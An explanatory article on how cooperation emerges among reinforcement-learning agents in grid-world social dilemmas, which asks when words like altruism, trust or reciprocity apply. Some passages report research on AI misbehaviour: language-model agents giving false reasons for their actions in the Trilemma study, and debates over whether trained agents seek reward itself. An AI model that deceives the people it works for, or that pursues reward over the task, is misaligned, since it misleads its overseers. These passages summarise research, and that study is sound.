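# When cooperation among reward-trained agents is evidence of altruism, trust or reciprocity

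## What happens in an emergent cooperation experiment?

Emergent cooperation is cooperation that artificial agents learn by trial and error rather than being programmed to cooperate. Researchers mostly study it in small video games played on a grid, where two to a dozen agents pick apples, clean a river or chase prey. The field draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose payoffs depend on what others choose, and on decades of research into how people share fisheries, pastures and irrigation water.

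Research on emergent cooperation has also borrowed words from human psychology. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and Fernando, 2018), for example, is about grid-world agents. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for these experiments, is more cautious. It says that its simple agents have no internal variables that correspond directly to trust or regard for others. Whether an experiment supports such words depends a good deal on how the researchers set it up.

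### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program, called an agent. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward, which is often zero. In their survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) stress that nobody tells the agent which actions to take, so it has to find good ones by trying them.

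In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues the observation was a small color image of the nearby grid, 16 cells by 21. The agent had eight actions: a step in any of four directions, a turn left or right, firing a beam, and standing still. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, in this case a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected discounted return:

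V = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and E is the average over randomness in the game and in the agents' choices. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the usual setting in these games, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.00003. The value of γ matters because the reward from cleaning a river or driving off a rival arrives many steps after the act.

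One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step it nudges the estimate toward what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the estimate, and s′ is the situation the agent is in after it acts. Early in training the agent acts at random. As training continues, it takes the action with the highest estimate more and more often, but it still makes some random moves so that it keeps exploring.

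Most of the experiments use independent learners, meaning that each agent runs its own copy of this process and treats its co-players as part of the environment. Wong and colleagues call the result a moving-target problem, because the best policy for one agent shifts whenever another agent's policy shifts. An independent learner can still respond to a co-player it sees on the screen, but the algorithm includes no step for reasoning about what the co-player is learning or aiming at.

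### Social dilemmas as matrices

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, yet each is tempted to defect or afraid of being exploited. The standard model is a two-player matrix game in which both players move once, at the same time. These are one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
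| Player defects | T = 4 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. Leibo and colleagues count a matrix game as a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four conditions, and the Prisoner's Dilemma passes them all:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (3 > 1).
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited (3 > 0).
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other (6 > 4).
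- Greed, T > R, or fear, P > S, or both: exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one (4 > 3), and mutual defection beats being exploited (1 > 0).

In other dilemmas, players have only one of these two motives to defect. In Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), a player may defect out of greed but not fear, because even being exploited is better than mutual defection. In Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), the only motive is fear. A player who expects the partner to cooperate does better by cooperating too, getting 4 rather than 3, so cooperation in a social dilemma isn't always a sacrifice, even in the payoff matrix.

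When the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperation can involve a whole strategy rather than a single move. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study agents that remember one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which allows 16 strategies. One of these cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. Barring random moves, two agents that follow it will cooperate forever if both start by cooperating and defect forever otherwise. The payoff matrix doesn't determine whether this strategy counts as cooperative, and classifying a strategy is harder when it consists of hundreds of steps across a map.

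### Four games

Four grid-world games recur in this literature. Leibo and colleagues introduced the two-player games, Gathering and Wolfpack.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth a reward of 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can fire a beam, and a rival hit twice drops out of the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

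In Wolfpack, two agents, the wolves, chase a prey. When either one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are within that radius. A wolf can hunt alone or coordinate with its partner.

In Cleanup, apples each worth a reward of 1 grow in a field, but only while a separate river stays clean enough. Waste builds up in the river, and agents can remove it with a cleaning beam. An agent can't pick apples while it is in the river, so each agent does best if another one cleans. If nobody cleans, no apples grow.

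In **Harvest**, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow back faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby, and if agents pick every apple in a patch, none grow back there for the rest of the episode. The group therefore gains if its members hold back, even though each agent gains by picking quickly.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Cleanup and Harvest in this form, with five agents. Each agent could also fine others with a beam that took 1 point from its user and 50 from its target. Harvest was developed from an earlier commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). In that game, the beam removed its target for 25 steps and took no points from either agent.

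Details like these vary from paper to paper, and some affect what an agent gives up by cooperating. In the 2018 version of Cleanup, an agent that cleans loses only time. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version in which the agent also loses 1 point each time it fires the cleaning beam. The names also vary. Benchmark suites such as *SocialJax* (2025) call the Harvest family Commons Harvest.

### From moves to policies

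None of the four games has an action labelled "cooperate", so researchers have to decide which policies count as cooperating and which as defecting before they can find out whether such a game is a social dilemma.

Leibo and colleagues build that decision into their definition. A sequential social dilemma consists of a game and two sets of policies with no member in common, one said to implement cooperation and the other defection. Researchers draw policies from the two sets, let them play each other in every pairing, and average the returns. Two cooperators give R, two defectors give P, and the mixed pairing gives S and T. If these four numbers satisfy the inequalities for at least some starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma. (By this test Gathering mostly yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas where it yielded a dilemma at all, and Wolfpack yielded all three of the matrix games above.)

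Behavior over many steps is a matter of degree, so the researchers sort policies into the two sets by applying cutoffs to a behavioral measure. In Gathering, the measure is aggressiveness, which is how often an agent fires its beam relative to the time both agents are in play. A policy below the lower cutoff counts as cooperative, and one above the higher cutoff counts as defecting. The researchers exclude policies that fall in between.

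*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey of the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes a dilemma of this kind as "not assumed but measured". The payoffs are indeed measured from actual play. But the researchers choose beforehand how to sort the policies, and a different behavioral measure could give different sets of policies and a different payoff matrix.

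### Schelling diagrams

A payoff matrix gets unwieldy with more players. Five players with two options each already make 32 combinations. The usual remedy comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), he studied either-or choices whose payoff depends only on how many other people choose the same way, such as whether to wear a helmet when most hockey players don't.

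Let C(x) be the average return of a cooperator, and D(x) that of a defector, when x of its co-players cooperate. A Schelling diagram plots both curves against x. With five players, x runs from 0 to 4, so the two curves have ten values in total. With two players, the four values are the entries of the payoff matrix: C(0) = S, C(1) = R, D(0) = P and D(1) = T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, C rises from 0 to 3 and D from 1 to 4. A defector therefore scores one point more than a cooperator whatever the other player does, although each player gets 3 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect.

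Hughes and colleagues use these curves to extend the definition to N players, dropping the condition about taking turns. A game with its two sets of policies is a sequential social dilemma if C(N − 1) > D(0), C(N − 1) > C(0), and the defector's curve lies above the cooperator's at small x (fear), at large x (greed), or at both.

One of the two motives can be present without the other. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) draws the diagrams for new variants of Cleanup and Harvest, with a language model controlling each of the five agents. In the Harvest variant, defectors earned more than cooperators at every x. In the Cleanup variant, an agent earned more by defecting when the other four cooperated, but there was no fear. A lone cleaner among defectors earned more than a defector did when nobody cooperated, because apples grow only if someone cleans. An agent that cleans in that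 situation may just want more apples for itself.

The curves in the diagram show what happens when two kinds of policy mix, and whoever draws the diagram names the two kinds. The names don't have to refer to cooperation. Perolat and colleagues also plotted fast players against slow ones, and agents with large networks against agents with small ones.

### Environment reward and subjective reward

The rules above set the reward the game gives, such as 1 for an apple. This is the environment reward, which many papers call extrinsic. Agents may be trained on a different signal, which Hughes and colleagues call the subjective reward. It is the environment reward plus any term the designers add. Leibo and colleagues added nothing, so the two rewards were the same in their experiments. Wang and colleagues added the output of a second small neural network, whose weights they evolved over generations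 of agents.

The added term can make an act look like a sacrifice when the agent's training signal pays for it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained seven agents in Clean Up, as their version spells it. Each agent kept a share s of its own reward and split the rest equally among its co-players:

R′_i = s R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) Σ R_j

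At s = 0.25, each apple a co-player eats adds 0.125 to an agent's subjective reward, while each apple the agent eats itself adds only 0.25. In one training run, an agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples. It received no environment reward for the work that let others eat, but its subjective reward rose with every apple they ate.

### Where the labels come from

The threshold is the official way to tell cooperators from defectors. To produce the policies that go into a matrix or a diagram, researchers usually do something else:

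| Study | Game | "Cooperators" | "Defectors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Gathering | Trained with plentiful apples and short removals | Trained with scarce apples and long removals |
| Leibo and colleagues | Wolfpack | Trained with a large capture radius and group bonus | Trained with a small radius and bonus |
| Hughes and colleagues | Cleanup | Able to clean, with a small group reward added | Unable to clean |
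| Hughes and colleagues | Harvest | Unable to pick apples in sparse areas | Able to pick anywhere |
| Willis and colleagues | Clean Up, Commons Harvest | Trained with most of their reward shared out | Trained on their own reward alone |
| Guo and colleagues | Variants of both | Language model prompted to care about the whole group | Same model prompted to care only about its own score |

Any of these methods can show that a game is a dilemma, provided the cooperators and defectors really behave differently. But the two labels describe different things in different studies. In the 2018 Cleanup diagram, defectors cannot clean, so they cannot be shirking. In Willis and colleagues' Clean Up, both groups tend to clean the river, and the cooperators typically start at a lower level of pollution. In Gathering, agents that fire the beam count as defectors, yet when Perolat and colleagues disabled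 the beam in their commons game, the apples ran out sooner because more agents were in play at any one time. The prompted language models were instructed to care about the group before they had done anything.

A label such as "cooperator" can thus mean that an agent rarely fires, was trained where apples were plentiful, lacks an ability, receives a share of other agents' income or has a particular line in its prompt. What are researchers already assuming when they use such a label?

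## What would it mean for a trained agent to be altruistic, trusting or reciprocal?

Suppose an agent in Cleanup spends most of an episode removing waste from the river, and its four co-players eat most of the apples that grow as a result. Someone who calls this agent altruistic could be making any of three claims. The claim about behavior is that the agent helped others and gave up reward by doing so. The claim about incentives is that it never got back enough reward to make up for what it gave up. The claim about motive is that it helped for the others' sake.

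The claim about behavior needs a baseline, which here is the number of apples the agent would have eaten if it hadn't cleaned. Suppose it cleans and eats 20. If other agents were cleaning too, it might have eaten 30 by staying in the field, so it gave up 10 by cleaning. If no other agent was cleaning, it would have eaten none, so it gained 20.

The claim about incentives depends on which reward you count. The full-time cleaner in Willis and colleagues' experiment gave up environment reward, but its training reward increased when others ate apples. When agents keep a quarter of their own reward, 300 more apples for the others add as much to such a cleaner's training reward as 150 more of its own.

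The claim about motive goes further than either, because an agent that has only learned to fire at waste on sight may give up reward to help others, get nothing in return, and still have no concern for them.

### Behavioral and psychological altruism

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson distinguished altruistic behavior from altruistic motives in *Unto Others* (1998), a book on the evolution of altruism. Biologists call an organism altruistic if its behavior lowers its own fitness, roughly the number of its descendants, and raises the fitness of others. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeats Sober and Wilson's point that such an organism needs no mind. Conversely, a parent who wants its children to do well for their own sake has an altruistic motive, but usually raises its own fitness by helping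 them.

The same distinction works for artificial agents, with reward in place of fitness. Behavioral altruism means benefiting another while making oneself worse off, whatever the reason. Psychological altruism means valuing another's welfare for its own sake. Doris and colleagues report that some social scientists also require, for behavioral altruism, that the helper have no foreseeable way to get compensation. Some primatologists and psychologists call any helping altruistic, even if the helper loses nothing.

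An altruistic motive doesn't require a sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes someone who is too ill to use a theater ticket and calls the box office so that somebody else can have it. The motive may be purely altruistic, though the caller loses nothing. Altruistic and self-interested motives can also mix, as when a driver slows down near children both for their sake and to avoid a penalty. So if researchers find that an agent gained overall by cleaning the river, they have shown that it made no sacrifice, but they still don't know whether it had any concern for the others.

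Philosophers explain motives by distinguishing ultimate desires from instrumental ones. If someone wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is on Main Street, their desire to go to Main Street is instrumental because it depends on their desire for an espresso. A psychological altruist has an ultimate desire for somebody else's well-being. In the river example, a self-interested agent would clean the river because that leads to apples it can eat, while an altruistic agent would clean it because that leads to apples its co-players can eat.

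Many ultimate desires are neither selfish nor altruistic. Doris and colleagues mention the desire that great works of art survive and the desire to do one's duty. An agent could be disposed to keep the river clean regardless of who eats as a result. So evidence that an agent isn't selfish doesn't show that it is altruistic.

Psychologists have tried to separate such motives in people by letting them get the selfish benefit without helping. In a 1981 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. The experimenters then asked whether they would take Elaine's place. Some could leave at once if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. People who help only to end their own discomfort should leave when leaving is easy. But students who had reason to feel empathy,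 because Elaine's values seemed close to their own, tended to help whether or not they could leave at once.

Another of these experiments examined fear of disapproval as a motive for helping. Students read notes from a lonely newcomer, Janet, and could offer to spend time with her. The experimenters asked some students to imagine Janet's feelings, and those students offered more time than the others even when nobody would learn of a refusal.

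Neither result is decisive. Someone who feels strong empathy with Elaine might expect to keep thinking about the shocks after leaving, so leaving would not be an escape. Still, the same method can be applied to the river. If an agent gets plenty of apples without cleaning and keeps cleaning anyway, it probably isn't cleaning to get apples for itself, although it may be cleaning out of habit.

Researchers need to observe a loss to the helper and a gain to someone else, relative to a stated baseline, before they call an agent behaviorally altruistic. They can call it psychologically altruistic only if they observe that its helping depends on the other's welfare in situations where self-interest and habit would lead it to act differently.

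### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. In her account, trusting people means relying on their good will toward oneself, while mere reliance can rest on their habits, their fear or their interest in profit. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbors used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. A customer can rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profits and also trust the shopkeeper not to want customers to come to harm. Trust also involves risk, and Baier first defines it as accepting vulnerability to ill will that the other person could show but that one doesn't expect.

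The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes "risk-assessment" views, which don't require good will. On these views, trusting people just means relying on them because the risk seems low. Critics object that this erases the difference between trust and reliance. Baier's good-will view also has problems. We seem to trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well, and a con artist relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim.

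In Cleanup, an agent might leave the river for the apple field while a co-player cleans. To show even that the agent relies on the co-player, researchers have to observe that it loses something if the co-player quits, that it could have stayed to clean, and that its choice depends on what it has seen this co-player do. On a risk-assessment view, such reliance is already trust. On Baier's view, the agent would also have to distinguish a co-player that cleans out of good will from one that cleans just as dependably out of routine, though the two would usually look the same on the screen.

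Punishment makes it even harder to show that one agent trusts another. If agents can fine each other, as in the version by Hughes and colleagues, the apple picker may be relying on the threat of a fine to keep the cleaner at work. The *Trust* entry notes that, beyond some point, the more people monitor and constrain others, the less they trust them.

### Reciprocity and unconditional kindness

An agent is reciprocal if its cooperation depends on how a co-player has behaved, either toward it (direct reciprocity) or toward others (indirect reciprocity). An agent that cleans regardless of what the others do may be kind, but it isn't reciprocating. Two agents that each clean unconditionally can produce the same totals as two that return each other's favors. The difference shows when one agent stops cleaning, because a reciprocating partner will cut back and an unconditional one won't.

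In Cleanup, an agent's behavior can depend on a co-player's only through the amount of waste in the river. When the co-player stops cleaning, waste builds up, and an agent that responds only to waste will clean more. It will clean less once the co-player starts again. Before calling an agent reciprocal, researchers would have to hold the waste fixed, change only what the co-player had done, and see the agent behave differently.

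We can know what an agent's cooperation depends on without knowing why it cooperates. The *Altruism* entry contrasts returning a borrowed book because one has promised to with giving someone a book because they will enjoy it. Only the gift is altruistic. People also return favors for different reasons. Someone who helps a person who was kind to them in childhood acts altruistically if they care about that person, but not if they are only repaying a debt. Others return a favor because they hope to receive another.

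### Two senses of "reward-maximizing"

One objection to psychological altruism in these agents is that each one maximizes its own reward, so whatever it does for others it really does for the reward. But "maximizes" can mean either that training selected the agent's policy for getting reward or that the agent pursues reward as a goal.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the first does not imply the second. Turner has in mind policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly. In simplified form, the update is:

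θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(a | o)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π(a | o) is the probability that the policy takes action a on observation o, and R is the return that followed. The ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, and α is again the learning rate. A high return therefore strengthens whatever in the network led to the action. But R appears only in the update, so an agent that has finished training will act the same way after someone switches the reward off, unless its observations include reward.

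Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. In one example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens things such as the robot's ability to spot trash and its tendency to grab it, but not thoughts about the button, because the robot had none. So when the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to press it.

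Turner argues that agents won't necessarily want reward just because training selects for agents that get a lot of it. By the same reasoning, humans would try to maximize genetic fitness, because evolution selected them for it, but they mostly don't. Training also selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. In Cleanup, it selects for removing waste and for making apples grow.

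The scope of this argument is disputed. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection has some force for the simplest agents in the cooperation literature, such as Q-learners, which pick actions by comparing explicit estimates of future reward. Turner also argues that theorems guaranteeing a reward-maximizing policy don't apply in the real world because no agent can try everything there, but an agent can do so many times in a matrix game with two moves.

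Other replies accept that selection doesn't settle which motive an agent has, but hold that reward-seeking is one of the more likely outcomes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) observes that several rival predictions, including reward-seeking, have the same justification, which is that an AI with the predicted motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favors. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and involves no unnecessary reasoning about means. *Physics of RL* (2026) proposes that training on diverse environments may favor habits of thought that work in all of them, such as thinking about reward.

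By that reasoning, an agent that has only played Cleanup is unlikely to seek reward, since it only needs to clean and pick apples. A language model trained on many kinds of tasks is more likely to do so. It has also read about reward before its reinforcement learning starts, a case that Turner's essay does not analyze.

### What training on reward leaves open

At least three kinds of policy could earn the same training reward for a cleaner whose subjective reward includes a share of everyone's apples, as long as they act alike. One pursues the reward signal, another keeps the river clean for its own sake, and another tries to get the co-players fed. One may be easier for a network to learn than the others. They could also behave differently later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) warns that identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes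 in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

So the fact that an agent learned from reward doesn't show whether its motives are prosocial or selfish. Calling a Gathering agent greedy because its designers rewarded it for its own apples is a claim about motive, and it needs the same kind of evidence as calling it altruistic.

People also learn from reward, and the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose view Doris and colleagues discuss, hold that this learning can give a person an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. They consider such a desire partly egoistic, since the person has it only because having it was rewarded. But they still count it as "non-classical" altruism, because the person wants someone else to do well. It is also disputed whether this view covers a concern for others that designers wrote into the reward.

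### Labels and mental states

An agent's motive is hard to establish, which is a reason to doubt whether researchers should use words like "altruistic" at all. The fullest versions of this argument are about language models and words such as "scheming" and "deception", but they also apply to cooperation.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were thrilled when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. The evidence fitted a more mundane explanation, that the apes signed more or less at random until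 they got what they wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues accept mental terms when there is evidence for everything the term implies. Deception, for example, requires giving false information while having an accurate picture of the facts. They also point out how much a cover story can affect our interpretation of the same behavior. A model that wavers between conflicting instructions sounds menacing if one of them is to shut itself down, but not if the choice is between two desserts.

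Cleanup also has a cover story. The same game could have a panel instead of a river, red lights instead of waste, and tokens instead of apples. The cleaner would then be an agent that switches off red lights, after which tokens appear and other agents collect them. The payoffs would be the same, but "altruistic" would no longer be the first word that comes to mind to describe that agent.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also object to reading a mental state into a label, and they sort evidence by the claims it can support. Behavioral evidence shows how often an agent does something in a particular setting, by a particular measure, such as how often the cleaner fires the cleaning beam. Functional evidence shows that the behavior reliably has some effect, such as more apples for the co-players across different maps and partners. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the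 behavior happens, which requires interventions and tests of rival explanations. Researchers might change who benefits from the cleaning, or alter part of the network, and see whether the agent stops cleaning. Gupta and colleagues would treat any claim about intent as unsupported without causal-mechanistic evidence.

Even claims about behavior alone can be unreliable, because they can depend on how the behavior is scored. Scoring the same language-model answers with different AI judges and cutoffs produced rates of misaligned answers from 3.7% to 12.9%. Sorting grid-world policies into cooperators and defectors also relies on cutoffs, so the results could vary in the same way.

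People who defend using goal words for trained agents appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, predicting its behavior on that basis, and keeping the description if the predictions work. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) relies on this defense. In its experiment, language-model agents divided up work in a simulated company where two employees had privately refused to work with a certain colleague. Of the 135 agents that ran on open-weight models and acted on this preference, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for doing so.

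Taraz and colleagues call this deception. In an appendix, they respond to the objection that a label doesn't establish a mental state by arguing that someone who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can predict the second half far better than someone who doesn't. They make no claim about whether the agent has the mental states that the same words would denote in a human. They also note that when one agent assures another of its support, the gesture may be strategic and need not reflect concern.

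For Summerfield and colleagues, the intentional stance is part of the problem, because people slip into it with anything that behaves a little like a person. That is a good reason to test a goal word against rivals, including one that mentions no goal. Here are three hypotheses about the river cleaner, with what each predicts if researchers change the game after training:

| Situation | It wants apples for itself | It wants its co-players to eat | It fires at any waste it sees |
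|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | Cleans | Cleans | Cleans |
| A wall keeps the agent away from the apples | Stops | Cleans | Cleans |
| A wall keeps its co-players away from the apples | Cleans | Stops | Cleans |
| Apples grow even if the river is dirty | Stops | Stops | Cleans |

In the ordinary game, all three hypotheses predict the agent's behaviour correctly, so its behaviour there is no reason to call it altruistic. If it kept cleaning behind its own wall but stopped in the last two situations, only the hypothesis about its co-players would fit. Critics and defenders would then have much less to argue about, because calling the agent altruistic would have led to a correct prediction where the other hypotheses led to wrong ones. The evidence would also come from the kind of interventions that Gupta and colleagues ask for.

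Other results would be harder to interpret. An agent that has never encountered a wall may keep cleaning, whatever its motive, because it doesn't register that its co-players are shut out. An agent that passes every test in the table might still be feeding its co-players as a means to something else, such as getting their help later. Checking for this requires formal tests of ends and means.

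## Did cooperating pay, or was defecting too hard to learn?

An agent may cooperate because cooperating earned it more reward, or because it never learned how to defect. Neither explanation involves concern for the co-player, so researchers need to rule both out before they look for a prosocial motive. Similarly, an agent may defect because that earned it more reward, or because cooperating was too hard to learn.

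In 2017, Leibo and colleagues examined both kinds of explanation by changing the payoffs of Gathering and Wolfpack and then changing the agents.

### Scarce apples and shared prey

The Gathering experiments varied how long an apple takes to grow back and how long an agent stays out of the game after its rival tags it with a beam. Agents trained for 40 million steps under each combination. They fired the beam more often when apples were scarcer or removals were longer.

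Tagging increases an agent's reward only by giving it time alone with the apples, which is worth more if it lasts longer or if the rival would have taken a large part of a small supply. When apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, time alone is worth nothing, and agents didn't learn to tag. Firing also helps against a rival that fires. Two agents that both fire tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone, while an agent that never fires back gets none.

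In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues varied the bonus for hunting together and the radius within which a wolf shares in a capture. The wolves made more joint captures when either was larger. Sometimes they met first and then chased the prey together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other. The wolf that waits also gets the larger reward, so its waiting need not be considerate. Part of the radius's effect may also come from the measure, which counts the wolves inside the radius at each capture. A larger radius could raise that count even if the wolves moved exactly as before.

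### Patience, experience and network size

Changing the agents had these effects:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor closer to 1 | More tagging | More lone hunting |
| Larger store of recent experience to learn from | Less tagging | Less lone hunting |
| Larger neural network | More tagging | Less lone hunting |

A discount factor (γ) closer to 1 makes an agent more patient. In Gathering, the reward for tagging is delayed. Suppose an agent gives up 2 apples now while it lines up its shots, and gains 5 extra apples about 20 steps later. Those 5 apples are worth 4.1 apples now if γ = 0.99, but 0.6 if γ = 0.9, so tagging increases the agent's discounted return only in the first case.

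The reverse happens in many repeated matrix games, where patience helps sustain cooperation because a player who defects today may lose a partner's cooperation tomorrow. Patient agents tend to choose whichever behavior has the delayed reward. The Wolfpack result is harder to explain, because waiting for a partner means putting off a reward to get a larger one, so one might expect patient wolves to wait more. Leibo and colleagues offer an explanation only for Gathering.

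"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" compared agents that learned from their last 100,000 steps with agents that learned from their last million. In Gathering, more experience of a rival helps an agent to tag and to avoid being tagged, but the paper suggests that it helps more with avoidance. In Wolfpack, more experience gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

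The effect of network size is the most useful evidence on this question. In Gathering, an agent that peacefully picks apples can almost ignore its rival, but one that tags has to find and aim at a moving target. Defecting is therefore the harder skill, and larger networks learn it better. In Wolfpack, cooperating is the harder skill because joint hunters have to coordinate, while a lone hunter can ignore its partner.

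Both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a payoff matrix alone would not predict that larger networks have opposite effects in the two games. The inequalities that define a sequential social dilemma, which Guo and colleagues still use in 2026, compare the returns of policies agents have already learned and leave out how hard each policy was to learn.

An agent in Gathering may therefore fire rarely for reasons other than kindness, either because firing doesn't increase its reward or because it never learned to fire well. Both reasons may apply to the policies that Leibo and colleagues used as cooperators in their payoff matrices. Those agents had trained where apples were plentiful and removals were short, so they had little to gain from learning to aim.

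### Is "aggressive" a safer word than "kind"?

The press took more interest in the agents that fired. ScienceAlert's *Google Deep Mind has learned to become highly aggressive in stressful situations* reported that "sabotage, greed, and aggression set in" as the agents became more complex, and that the system turned aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose". But an agent in Gathering is rewarded for its own apples, not for finishing ahead of its rival, so it can't lose in that sense. The only evidence for aggression was how often the agents fired the beam.

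How often an agent fires doesn't show whether it is kind or hostile. An agent may fire often because firing has tended to come before more apples, and have no other tendency to harm its rival. Agents fire less when apples are plentiful, which fits this explanation well.

Leibo and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which belongs to a family of algorithms that many researchers consider the leading candidate theory of how animals form habits. They therefore interpret their model as covering only the part of cooperative behavior that arises "by habit" rather than through conscious deliberation. The same limit applies to defecting. One could look for a habit by moving an agent trained among scarce apples to a map with plenty of them. If it kept firing there even though this reduced its reward, neither strategy nor greed would explain the behavior well.

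DeepMind's announcement, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), suggests treating the trained agents as an approximation to "homo economicus", the rational individual of economic theory. This description fits the results on scarcity better than the ones on network size. A fully rational agent would tag whenever tagging earned it more reward, but agents with small networks tagged less than agents with large ones under the same rules.

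The Gathering experiment is informative about incentives and learning, but not very informative about temperament. Every agent had a beam, and how much they used it depended on the supply of apples, the length of removals and the size of the network. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, therefore goes too far in claiming that we can learn "nothing at all" from the experiment because an AI that plays a game with lasers will naturally fire them.

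### A gift that costs nothing

In Gathering, payoffs and difficulty both affect what agents learn. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) introduces a task where cooperating doesn't reduce an agent's own reward, so a failure to cooperate must have another cause.

Two agents share a small grid with one key and two locked doors, one for each agent. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door. If both doors are open within 150 steps, each agent gets another 1.0. To earn this extra reward, whoever finds the key first has to drop it after using it so that the other agent can pick it up. Each agent sees only the nine cells around its position, and an agent that comes across the key can't tell whether its partner left it there. Malenfant and Richards call the drop a "hidden gift" and describe such gifts as altruistic acts.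 They named the task after Manitokan, a practice among Plains Indigenous nations of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

Here is what the first agent earns in total, depending on what it does after opening its door:

| First agent | Partner then opens its door | Partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key | Impossible | 0.5 |
| Drops the key | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Dropping the key never leaves the agent worse off. If the partner opens its door k steps later with probability p, the drop adds pγ^k to the agent's expected return. With p = 0.2, k = 30 and γ = 0.99, that is about 0.15. Neither greed nor fear gives the agent a reason to keep the key, so this isn't a social dilemma. The drop isn't behavioral altruism, because the agent gives up nothing. It also doesn't require trust, because an agent that has already opened its door isn't vulnerable to its partner's actions.

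Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning methods, several of them designed to work out how much each member of a team contributed to a shared reward. With every method, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. With four of the methods, they completely stopped dropping the key.

Selfishness can't explain this. A selfish agent would drop the key for the chance of another 1.0. Agents trained with some of the methods, including QMIX and COMA, also did badly at opening their own doors, which a selfish agent should certainly do.

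The hard part seems to be learning when to drop the key. An agent that drops it too early may lose its own reward of 0.5, and even one that drops it at the right time gets nothing extra unless its partner has learned to find and use the key. In the initial version of the task, agents also had no direct record of having dropped the key, which made it hard to connect the later reward with the drop.

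Malenfant and Richards tested this explanation by giving the agents more information. Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it was holding the key didn't help. When each agent was also told its own last action, agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method opened both doors far more often than random agents did, although results varied a lot between runs. Agents trained with the other methods still failed, even with this information.

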